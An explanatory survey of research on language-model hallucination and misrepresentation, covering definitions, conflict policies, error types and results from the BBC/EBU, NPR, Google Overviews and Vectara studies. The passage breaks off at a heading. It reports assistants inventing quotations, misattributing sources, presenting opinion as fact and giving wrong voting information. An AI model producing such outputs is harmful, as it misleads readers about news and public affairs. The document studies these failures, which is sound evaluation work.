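# Hallucination by language models in complex, ambiguous and politically sensitive texts

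## What counts as hallucination when a text is complex, ambiguous or disputed?

In research on artificial intelligence, hallucination is language model output that the relevant source, or the facts, do not support. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with no external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews the term's history and records an objection to the term, that a model does not misperceive anything, because it is indifferent to truth.

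A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. Training sets these probabilities from very large collections of writing. No step in this process checks the text against a document or against real-world facts, and Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* that the result can be fluent, highly confident and wrong.

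Most people use these models through assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An assistant can answer from what the model learned in training or from documents. In a grounded task, the model must answer only from documents that someone supplies. In the simplest case, the user pastes or uploads a text, and the software places all of it in the context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once. If the material is too long, or if nobody has chosen the documents beforehand, the software first searches for relevant passages and the model answers from those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The web-search modes of the large commercial assistants work this way, as Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) note in *DRAGged into Conflicts*.

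In practice, systems combine the two methods, and the user may not notice. According to OpenAI's guide *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the system puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text into a context window that holds about 200 pages. If a single document is longer, the system puts only the first 110,000 tokens in the window and leaves the rest in a search index. OpenAI says this works well for specific questions but can struggle with summaries of very large documents or comparisons of several large files. A dissenting opinion on page 400 of an inquiry report would therefore reach the model only if a search retrieved it.

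### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with the source text supplied, whether or not the source is true. It is factual if it agrees with the world. An accurate summary of a false press release is faithful but not factual.

A summary can be factually correct and still include information that its source does not contain. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article did not give the year.

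The same study introduced the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, which the field still uses. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan, a candidate in the article, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the source, as when another summary gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel. Later surveys, such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), use a simpler version in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output adds something that cannot be verified from it.

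Maynez and colleagues had annotators read machine-written one-sentence summaries of 500 articles. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that isn't in the article, were false. The systems they tested are long obsolete, so these rates don't describe current models. Maynez and colleagues also reported no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may add true information that the article lacks, but they favoured allowing it because good human summaries draw on background knowledge too.

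*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives such additions their own label, "out-dependent". A summary sentence is out-dependent if it follows from the document combined with outside knowledge, but not from the document alone. In the paper's example, an article mentions that a golfer wore a green jacket, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament. Readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket will see a paraphrase, while others will see an unsupported claim. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences labelled in the study were out-dependent.

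The term's usage has since changed further. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data, whereas Maynez and colleagues measured it against the document. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for confident errors and exclude answers that express doubt. To classify an error, they reword the question several ways. They call the error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording brings out the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does and none of the answers express doubt.

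The proposal is useful for quiz questions, but it assumes that each question has one known right answer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarises a formal argument that every computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs. That argument also assumes one right answer, because it compares the model with a function that gives the sole correct output for each input. There is often no such answer for a contested document, one whose claims or meaning informed parties dispute.

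### The reference world and the conflict policy

Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model that has this passage in front of it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage. A researcher who works on general question answering might call it correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first released in December 2025, use this case to argue that every definition of hallucination has three settings, which researchers usually leave unstated:

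- The reference world, W, fixes what counts as true for the task. It can be a single document, a database, or the facts of the real world.
- The view, V, is the part of that world which the model can see when it answers.
- The conflict policy, P, is the rule that says which source counts, or how to report them, when sources disagree.

With these in place, an evaluator breaks the output into separate claims and gives each a truth value, T, which depends on W and P and can be true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that a company earned $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations, but the summary states that it earned $2.1 billion and exceeded them. If the article is the whole reference world and nothing may override it, the revenue claim is true and the claim about expectations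 is false, so the summary contains a hallucination.

Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a claim marked as unknown does not make an output a hallucination. If a model invents a population for a fictional country and no document gives one, they mark the number as unknown, whereas Maynez and colleagues would have counted it as an extrinsic hallucination. The older, broader rule seems better for grounded tasks, because an invented number misleads someone who asks what a report contains, even if nobody can refute the number.

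The conflict policy is where contested documents cause trouble. Here is an invented committee report on a rent-subsidy pilot, cut down to four sentences:

> The housing ministry states that the pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent in three districts. The national auditor disputes the figure and puts the fall at 10 per cent. The majority of the committee wants the pilot to continue; one member, Ms Oren, dissents and would end it. The ministry should publish the eviction records it withheld before 1 June.

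The claim "The pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent in three districts" can be true, false or unknown for the same report and summary, depending on the policy for handling conflicting figures. It is true if the responsible ministry's figures prevail and false if the auditor's do. If each figure is attributed only to the party that gave it, the claim itself is unknown, and only "the ministry states that..." is true.

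Some files come with a rule that everyone accepts for resolving conflicts between sources, such as that an appeal judgment overrides the judgment below it. The committee report has no such rule, and its parties would not agree on one, since choosing between the ministry and the auditor would mean deciding the dispute. Liu and colleagues concede that conflict policies "may also be subjective when sources disagree", and ask only that evaluators state the policy they use. This is reasonable and makes results comparable, but it doesn't establish that the chosen policy is right.

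Existing tests contain such policies, though they don't always state them prominently. Ding and colleagues removed self-contradictory documents from their collection. Their annotation rules also treat quotations and citations with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may state their contents with confidence. Under that rule, "The pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent in three districts" would pass as faithful because the ministry is a named source. The same sentence with 10 per cent would also pass. The rule does little harm on ordinary news and saves annotators much argument, but in a contested file it would hide one of the most important errors.

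Cattan and colleagues, at Google Research, went about it more openly. They sorted search results for 458 questions by how the sources relate to one another, and set an expected behaviour for each relation, which amounts to a separate conflict policy for each:

| Relation between the sources | What the model should do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | Answer plainly | 161 |
| They give different but compatible answers | Combine them, without staging a debate | 115 |
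| They hold conflicting opinions or research findings | Set out the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Some are out of date | Prefer the recent ones | 62 |
| Some are false or misleading | Disregard those | 5 |

Annotators separated compatible answers from conflicting ones by asking whether a single person could reasonably accept all of them. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each case and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. The study still describes the boundaries between some categories as often subtle.

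When a file is politically contested, the parties also dispute how to classify the conflict between its sources. The ministry might call the auditor's 10 per cent out of date, the auditor might call the ministry's 30 per cent misleading, and an outsider would probably see two conflicting findings. Each description leads to a different "correct" summary, so "error" is partly undefined for such texts. But a summary that says the auditor put the fall at 50 per cent is an error under any policy that anyone would defend.

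### Complexity, ambiguity and political sensitivity

It is easy to speak of "difficult" texts and to run together three difficulties that have different remedies.

A text's complexity comes from its length, the number of documents and the connections between them. A complex text can still have a definite meaning. If a figure on page 12 depends on a footnote on page 310, a careful reader with enough time will interpret the figure correctly, and so will a model with both pages in its context. Better search and longer context windows help with complex texts.

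An ambiguous text supports several readings, and further reading may not settle which is meant. In the last sentence of the committee report, "before 1 June" can modify "publish", which gives the ministry a deadline, or "withheld", which only identifies the records. Ding and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in a real summary, which said that a chemical plant had moved because of "protests in 2007". The year could date the protests or the move, and the source supported only the first reading. They label a sentence ambiguous when its readings would receive different labels. Fewer than 1% of their sentences qualified, so a test built from ordinary articles contains very few such cases.

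A text is politically sensitive because of the situation around it, in which parties care which reading or version is accepted. A short, clear sentence about a border can be extremely sensitive, while an ambiguous clause in an old manual may matter to nobody. Sensitivity makes errors more serious and, where the parties reject each other's sources, leaves no agreed rule for resolving conflicts between them.

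Whether a summary counts as a hallucination can depend on how a single pronoun is read. In a news article in Ding and colleagues' collection, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and Russia replies that the jet was over Syria. According to a model's summary, Turkey claimed that the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. If "its" refers to Turkey, the summary contradicts the article and has Turkey concede that the jet was over Syria. Ding and colleagues label the summary's sentence ambiguous because they allow for another reading, in which the article supports it. That reading seems strained, and the annotators of an earlier benchmark had all marked the same sentence as an unwanted error.

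Careful people sometimes disagree even about much plainer material. Atasoy and colleagues took summaries of news articles on which two models and the original human labels did not all agree, and had two adjudicators judge them again, each using their own idea of hallucination. The adjudicators agreed on 88% of 41 cases from one dataset and 83% of 100 cases from another.

### Types of error

Misrepresentation is the wider class of errors that give a false picture of a text, including errors that add no invented content. A different faulty summary of the committee report can illustrate each of the main types.

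| Error type | Faulty summary | Invented fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: adding something the source does not contain | "The pilot cost £40 million." | Yes |
| Contradiction: stating the opposite of the source | "The auditor accepts the ministry's figure of 30 per cent." | Yes |
| Attribution loss: turning what a named party claimed into a plain statement of fact | "The pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent in three districts." | No |
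| Overgeneralisation: stating a claim more broadly than the source does | "The ministry states that rent subsidies cut evictions by 30 per cent." | Borderline: the figure is real, the scope is not |
| Omission: leaving out something the reader needs | "The ministry states that the pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent in three districts, and most of the committee wants it to continue." | No |
| False consensus: reporting agreement where the sources disagree | "The committee wants the pilot to continue." | No, though "every member" would add one |
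| Silent choice of reading: settling an ambiguity without saying so | "The committee wants the ministry to publish the withheld records by 1 June." | No, on one of the two readings |

Only the first two rows clearly contain an invented fact. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union compiled from real answers to news questions, covers a similarly wide range of errors. It lists 38 failure modes, three of which have "fabricated" or "hallucinated" in their names. Others include a missing viewpoint, opinion that isn't labelled as opinion, and inaccurate scope. For the last of these, the toolkit cites a ChatGPT answer that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", when seven was the number for the UK alone. In another example, the AI search engine Perplexity presented surrogacy as banned in the Czech Republic,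 where the law neither permits nor forbids it.

Attribution loss is especially easy to miss because every word of the summary may appear in the source. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, uses the term "factwashing" for a rewrite that keeps a claim but drops who made it or how sure they were. In a follow-up experiment, Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims, each followed by a caveat in parentheses, such as a note that nobody had confirmed it. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then had to compress eight notes at a time into 25 words. It dropped the claim in 52% of trials, kept it with its caveat in 21%, and kept it as bare fact in 28%, so more than half of the surviving claims lost their caveat. When Kwon put the source and the degree of certainty into labelled fields, the share kept as bare fact fell to 11%. The compression was far harsher than in a normal summary, so the rates do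 not carry over to everyday use, but the experiment isolates the error well because the model only had to shorten the notes.

Evaluators can make the same mistake when they break a summary into claims for checking. Liu and colleagues warn that "X is true" and "X is likely true" must remain separate claims. "The ministry states X" must also remain separate from X, because it does not entail X. If the evaluator's list contains only X, a summary that keeps the attribution and one that drops it will receive the same score.

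Omission is a different problem because it leaves no sentence to check. Whether the summary needed to include the auditor's objection depends on what the reader wanted to know and how much room there was. All summaries leave things out, and a one-line answer to "Does the pilot continue?" might reasonably leave out the eviction figures.

One summary can contain several of these types of error. "The pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent, and the committee wants it to continue" invents nothing, but it omits the ministry as the source, the limit to three districts, the auditor's objection and Ms Oren's dissent. An evaluator who checks only for invented facts would pass it. One who counts faulty summaries would record one failure, and one who counts errors would record four.

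## How often do AI assistants misrepresent news and public affairs?

Published failure rates for AI answers about news and politics range from about 7% to 90%. Most of the spread comes from what the testers counted as a failure, though the products also differ in quality. Some testers counted answers with any serious flaw, including a missing link. Others counted individual claims that the cited page doesn't support, and others counted only answers that failed to correct a known falsehood.

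### The BBC and EBU studies

The BBC ran the first large test in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. It asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. The BBC opened its website to the assistants for the test, and BBC journalists who knew the topics graded the answers (Owen, 2025). They found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. Including minor problems, the share was 91% (Digital Content Next, 2025).

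Advanced Television (2025) reported two narrower figures that are closer to hallucination in the strict sense. The assistants introduced factual errors in 19% of answers that cited BBC content, and 13% of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles either differed from the original or did not exist in the article.

The BBC then repeated the study on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They chose 30 core questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and put them to the free versions of the same four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies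 from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. Some also added questions about local stories, bringing the total to just over 3,000 answers. The main figures use only the 2,709 answers to core questions.

The graders were 271 journalists, who did not know which assistant had written each answer. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding words that imply a view the source doesn't express. The possible ratings for each criterion were no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader".

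They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. The counts in EBU's appendix give the following percentages of answers with significant issues:

| Criterion | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Accuracy, leaving quotations aside | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
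| Accuracy of quotations (answers that contain any) | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Editorialising (answers that use the broadcaster's content) | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

If the two accuracy rows are combined, 20% of all answers had a significant accuracy issue.

Without Gemini, the rate of significant sourcing issues falls from 31% to 18%, and the rate of significant issues of any kind falls from 45% to about a third. EBU counts the lack of any direct link as a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. More than half of its answers made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to RTVE and other sources". EBU suspects that Gemini named the broadcaster because the prompt asked for its sources. If so, the 72% figure overstates how often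 such issues occur when people ask a question without that request. Gemini had the lowest error rate of the four assistants on facts outside quotations.

Some of the errors were fabrications. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented quotations from the Unite union and the city council, and reworded a third quotation, from the union's leader. Other errors misrepresented real figures. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Because ChatGPT left out the 29, the share of studied events that climate change had intensified appeared to be 11% instead of 86%.

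The category of opinion presented as fact is close to what the previous section called attribution loss. A Copilot answer for Radio-Canada presented as fact the White House's explanation that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. Several economists had rejected this explanation. Another Copilot answer, for Czech Radio, included the claim that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", a view taken from an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra.

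The rate for this category was 6% overall and ranged from 1% to 17% among individual broadcasters. It is probably higher for texts full of disputed claims, because the questions included how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, which involves almost no opinion that could be misattributed.

Results also varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", compared with 9% for the World Cup question. Political sensitivity can't fully explain these differences, since the rate was only 16% for "Why does Trump want to buy Greenland?" but 47% for the question about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a figure that kept changing. The EBU concluded that assistants struggle with fast-moving stories, intricate timelines, detailed information,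 and topics where they must attribute claims properly.

### What the 45% measures

The broadcasters were grading how other companies' products treated their own journalism, and in the same report they call for more control over their content and for attention from regulators. Hiding the assistants' names helps prevent graders from favouring one company over another, but not from judging all of them too harshly. However, project teams checked that each significant issue had clear evidence and was classified correctly, which is more likely to remove unfair complaints than to find errors the first reader missed.

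EBU gives no figure for how often two journalists would rate the same answer alike. On the same core questions, the rate of significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, but chance alone would not explain so wide a gap. EBU suggests that the assistants' command of each language, the broadcaster's web presence and the graders' strictness may all have contributed, but the study was not designed to separate these factors.

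An answer can have a significant issue without being false. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini replied that the matter was too widely known to need a link to NOS. Such an answer could be entirely true and still fail on sourcing. ChatGPT cited an article by the Swiss broadcaster SRF for the statement that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the article said that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary. ChatGPT misrepresented its source, whether or not the statement is correct.

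The 20% figure for accuracy is a better guide than the 45% figure to how often an answer is materially wrong. EBU acknowledges that all news organisations make these kinds of errors, but the journalists did not grade any human-written explainers under the same rules, so neither figure has a human baseline.

A later test shows how much the results depend on what counts as a flaw. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, describes expert judgments of 12,542 answers from four chatbots. On questions about the US midterm elections, it reports a 90% chance of a materially flawed answer. A flaw could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. More than half of the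 flawed answers were therefore flawed only in their slant or choice of sources.

### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC's own results allow a rough comparison over six months. In the first round, 51% of 362 answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% of 237 in the second, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that chance could explain with samples of this size. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy.

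The two rounds also differed in ways that should have had opposite effects on the results. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which should have made the second round's results worse. But the second round's organisers had to fix their questions further in advance, so fewer questions concerned breaking news, which is hard for assistants.

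Both rounds tested products that are now old, with ChatGPT still running GPT-4o. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested newer models over two weeks in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reporting in six regional services and put them to six chatbots. The best systems answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, even when the events were only hours old. Their accuracy was 11–13% lower when they answered in their own words. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI adds that performance was weaker in Hindi and dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly wrong premise.

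These results suggest that current assistants are good at finding a recent fact. They provide little evidence about whether an assistant still attributes a minister's claim to the minister, because a question with one correct option cannot test that.

AI assistants now decline far fewer questions, which has probably increased the number of errors. They refused 3% of questions in the BBC's first round and 0.5% in the EBU study. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, regularly tests ten chatbots by asking them about false claims in the news. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the share of responses with false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, according to figures cited by the EBU. Among the questions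 they answered, the share with false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the overall increase came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined.

### Google's AI Overviews

Many people read AI summaries of public affairs without opening an assistant. Google places its AI Overviews above the ordinary search results and says they reach more than 2 billion users. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared.

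They used a language model to split each overview into single factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the overview's cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support: 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed with one another. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling their differences, agreed with 98.

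The true rate may be lower than 11%. The researchers' software could not read posts and videos on social media, which the overviews often cite. The rate would fall to about 5.3% if those posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them. The software also wrongly flagged some claims about weather forecasts and school closures because the cited pages had changed by the time it read them.

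Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews, and the other 58% contained at least one unsupported claim, although only 11% of all claims were unsupported. The error rate therefore depends heavily on whether one counts claims or answers, and comparing the 11% with EBU's 45% would wrongly suggest that overviews are four times as reliable as assistants.

Political overviews did better than most, with support for 93.65% of their claims. But that figure comes from only 162 overviews, for questions that Google's system treated as suitable. Google says it shows fewer overviews on sensitive topics, and one appeared for 7.5% of political searches, compared with 13.7% of all searches.

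The method also detects some kinds of error better than others. Xu and colleagues checked whether the cited pages support what the overview states, but not what the overview left out, so a summary that accurately gave only one side of a dispute could get a perfect score. Their rules for splitting the text also required each claim to state a fact about the world rather than about the source. This makes claims easier to check but works poorly for disputed material, where who made a claim is often the main thing a reader needs to know.

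In another test of Google's AI Overviews, correct answers became more common but were less often fully supported by the linked pages. The AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google upgraded the model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, Search Engine Land reported. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Google called the test flawed and said that it does not reflect what people search for. TechSpot notes that Oumi relied on AI tools for the grading, which can also make errors.

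### Why chatbots did well on foreign propaganda

The most favourable recent result comes from a test that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard started from 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question about whether it had happened and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All six chatbots tested rejected that premise.

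NPR asked three things about each answer:

- Does the opening give the right answer or challenge the false premise?
- Does the body accurately analyse the claim or its sources at any point?
- Does the answer reach the right conclusion?

Three yeses counted as a "debunk", three noes as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled". The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article drafted with AI and edited by people, reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed to challenge the story at all, compared with 18 of 120 results pages (15%) from ordinary search engines. A results page failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

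The AI summaries that search engines put above their links did worse than both. They still debunked most of the stories overall, but Bing's failed more than half the time, while Google's usually succeeded. Google objected that many of the failed responses offered useful context and links, and that the questions did not reflect normal use.

A muddled answer could still mislead badly. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report; the claim came from a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

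NPR and the EBU tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Every story in the NPR test was false, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one. Such checks seem to help a great deal. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. But a fact-check can't settle whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. A good answer has to report who says so and on what grounds, and assistants often get this wrong.

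NPR also graded differently, judging the gist of each answer and its central facts without checking every sentence. If an answer correctly said that Russia shelled the monastery, but misquoted a Ukrainian official and linked to a page that doesn't exist, NPR would record a debunk, and EBU's journalists would probably record significant issues with both accuracy and sourcing.

Some of the difference may also be real progress, since the chatbots had more than a year to improve between the two tests. The studies can't show how much, because they used different questions and grading. NewsGuard's own 2024 audit is a closer comparison, though it used different false stories. NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in a third of their answers.

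### Voting information

Questions about how to vote usually have one correct answer, but assistants still get some of them wrong. Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue reported for NPR that chatbots were giving wrong information about voting (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). They were also recommending candidates, which raised concerns that they could influence people's votes.

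Errors about voting rules have little to do with ambiguity or political dispute. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, notes that voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next, so an answer that is right for one county may be wrong for another. Better data is the obvious remedy, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT now uses official voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local election officials.

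Accuracy seems to have improved since the 2024 election. In a 2024 test, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* found that most testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, found that accuracy was improving but that answers were incomplete and inconsistent.

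Cautious answers can also mislead. In the Proof News test, Claude called the allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld the result. This error is the opposite of false consensus, because the model presented a question as open when the evidence had largely settled it.

### Bad sources or bad reading?

An assistant that searches the web can go wrong by choosing a poor page or by misreading a good one. The field tests mostly count these two errors together. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Copilot may have read the article correctly, but it wrongly treated it as current. Press Gazette reported that Deborah Turness, the head of BBC News, complained that the assistants in the first BBC study did not distinguish current from archive material.

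Gemini, by contrast, cited the right document but misrepresented it. It told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited describes the tariffs as a punishment for the two countries' failure to act against fentanyl trafficking. Better search would have prevented the first error but not this one.

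Assistants sometimes mistake a lack of coverage for a denial. Perplexity found no coverage of Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not made the salute.

In an earlier test, in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University measured how well AI search engines cite news articles. The search engines were wrong more than 60% of the time and rarely admitted uncertainty, according to *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025). The test covered the search stage, in which the systems identify and link to articles, so it doesn't show how well they would have summarised an article they were given.

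In the EBU study, journalists found significant inaccuracies in 15% of answers that named the broadcaster's own content as a source. This is the closest the study comes to isolating misreading, but some answers in this group didn't link to anything the broadcaster had published, so the assistant may never have opened a relevant article. Newsroom tests on a fixed set of documents avoid this problem because the testers know exactly what the model was given to read.

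## How faithful are summaries of documents the model has been given?

Even when testers choose the documents, published error rates range from under 1% to 40% or more, and they can vary widely for nearly the same model. In 2025, versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 2.6% of summaries on a test of short news articles, in about 7% of outputs on a second test, and in 40% of answers about a file of news and legal documents. The tests used different documents, tasks and graders, and some of the gap comes from what the testers counted.

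### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for retrieval-augmented generation, has run a public leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023. Vectara asks each model to summarise articles using only what each article contains. A hallucination detector called HHEM then compares each summary with its article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that are hallucinated by this measure. The rate excludes articles the model declined to summarise, and Vectara reports separately how often each model answered.

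The first version of the test behind Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and Daily Mail news stories. On the leaderboard of 12 August 2025, five models, including Vectara's own, had hallucination rates below 1%. The lowest rate was 0.6%, for a model from the Chinese company Ant Group.

By then the test no longer separated strong models from weak ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scored 1.9%, better than Claude Opus 4.1 (4.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (6.8%), both far more capable at most other tasks. Near the top, Ant Group's model scored 0.6% and GPT-5 on its high setting scored 1.4%, a difference of about seven summaries.

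The rates cover only the 831 of 1,000 documents that no model rejected. Vectara says that none of the documents was illicit, but trigger words set off some content filters. Dropping the rejected documents kept the comparison fair, but it probably also removed many stories about violence and other sensitive subjects.

In late 2025 Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include politics, law, medicine and finance. The new instructions forbid the model to infer anything and limit the summary to a fifth of the article's length. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These models are now about a year old, so the figures don't describe current ones.

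The harder articles affected some models much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate barely changed from its 2.9% on the short articles, while the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 2.4% to more than 10%.

Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of longer articles and of those it classed as highly complex, which make up about half of the set. Its example of a complex text is a manual explaining how a chip's pins determine how a device starts up. The manual is neither ambiguous nor disputed, so a model that summarises it accurately could still present a minister's claim as fact when summarising a political text.

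Vectara also sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. High published rates make these products look more necessary. More basically, any mistakes HHEM makes affect the rates. It can't have wrongly flagged many good summaries of the short articles, or no model could have had a rate as low as 0.6%, but it may have missed bad ones.

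Results from another grader suggest that it did. FaithJudge, which at least one former Vectara employee helped to develop, is an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output. Before it grades a summary, it receives examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other models' outputs about the same article. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), it agrees with human judgments notably more often than earlier automatic methods. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists much higher rates than Vectara's August table for the same or closely related versions of several models:

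| Model | Vectara, short articles (%) | FaithJudge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high setting) | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 7.7 | 9.8 |

FaithJudge also grades answers to questions, so the change of grader may not explain the whole gap. The models' order also changed, with DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate nearly ten times o3-mini's on Vectara's test but lower than o3-mini's on FaithJudge. Small differences on either leaderboard are therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another for summarising documents.

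### Questions about the TikTok ban

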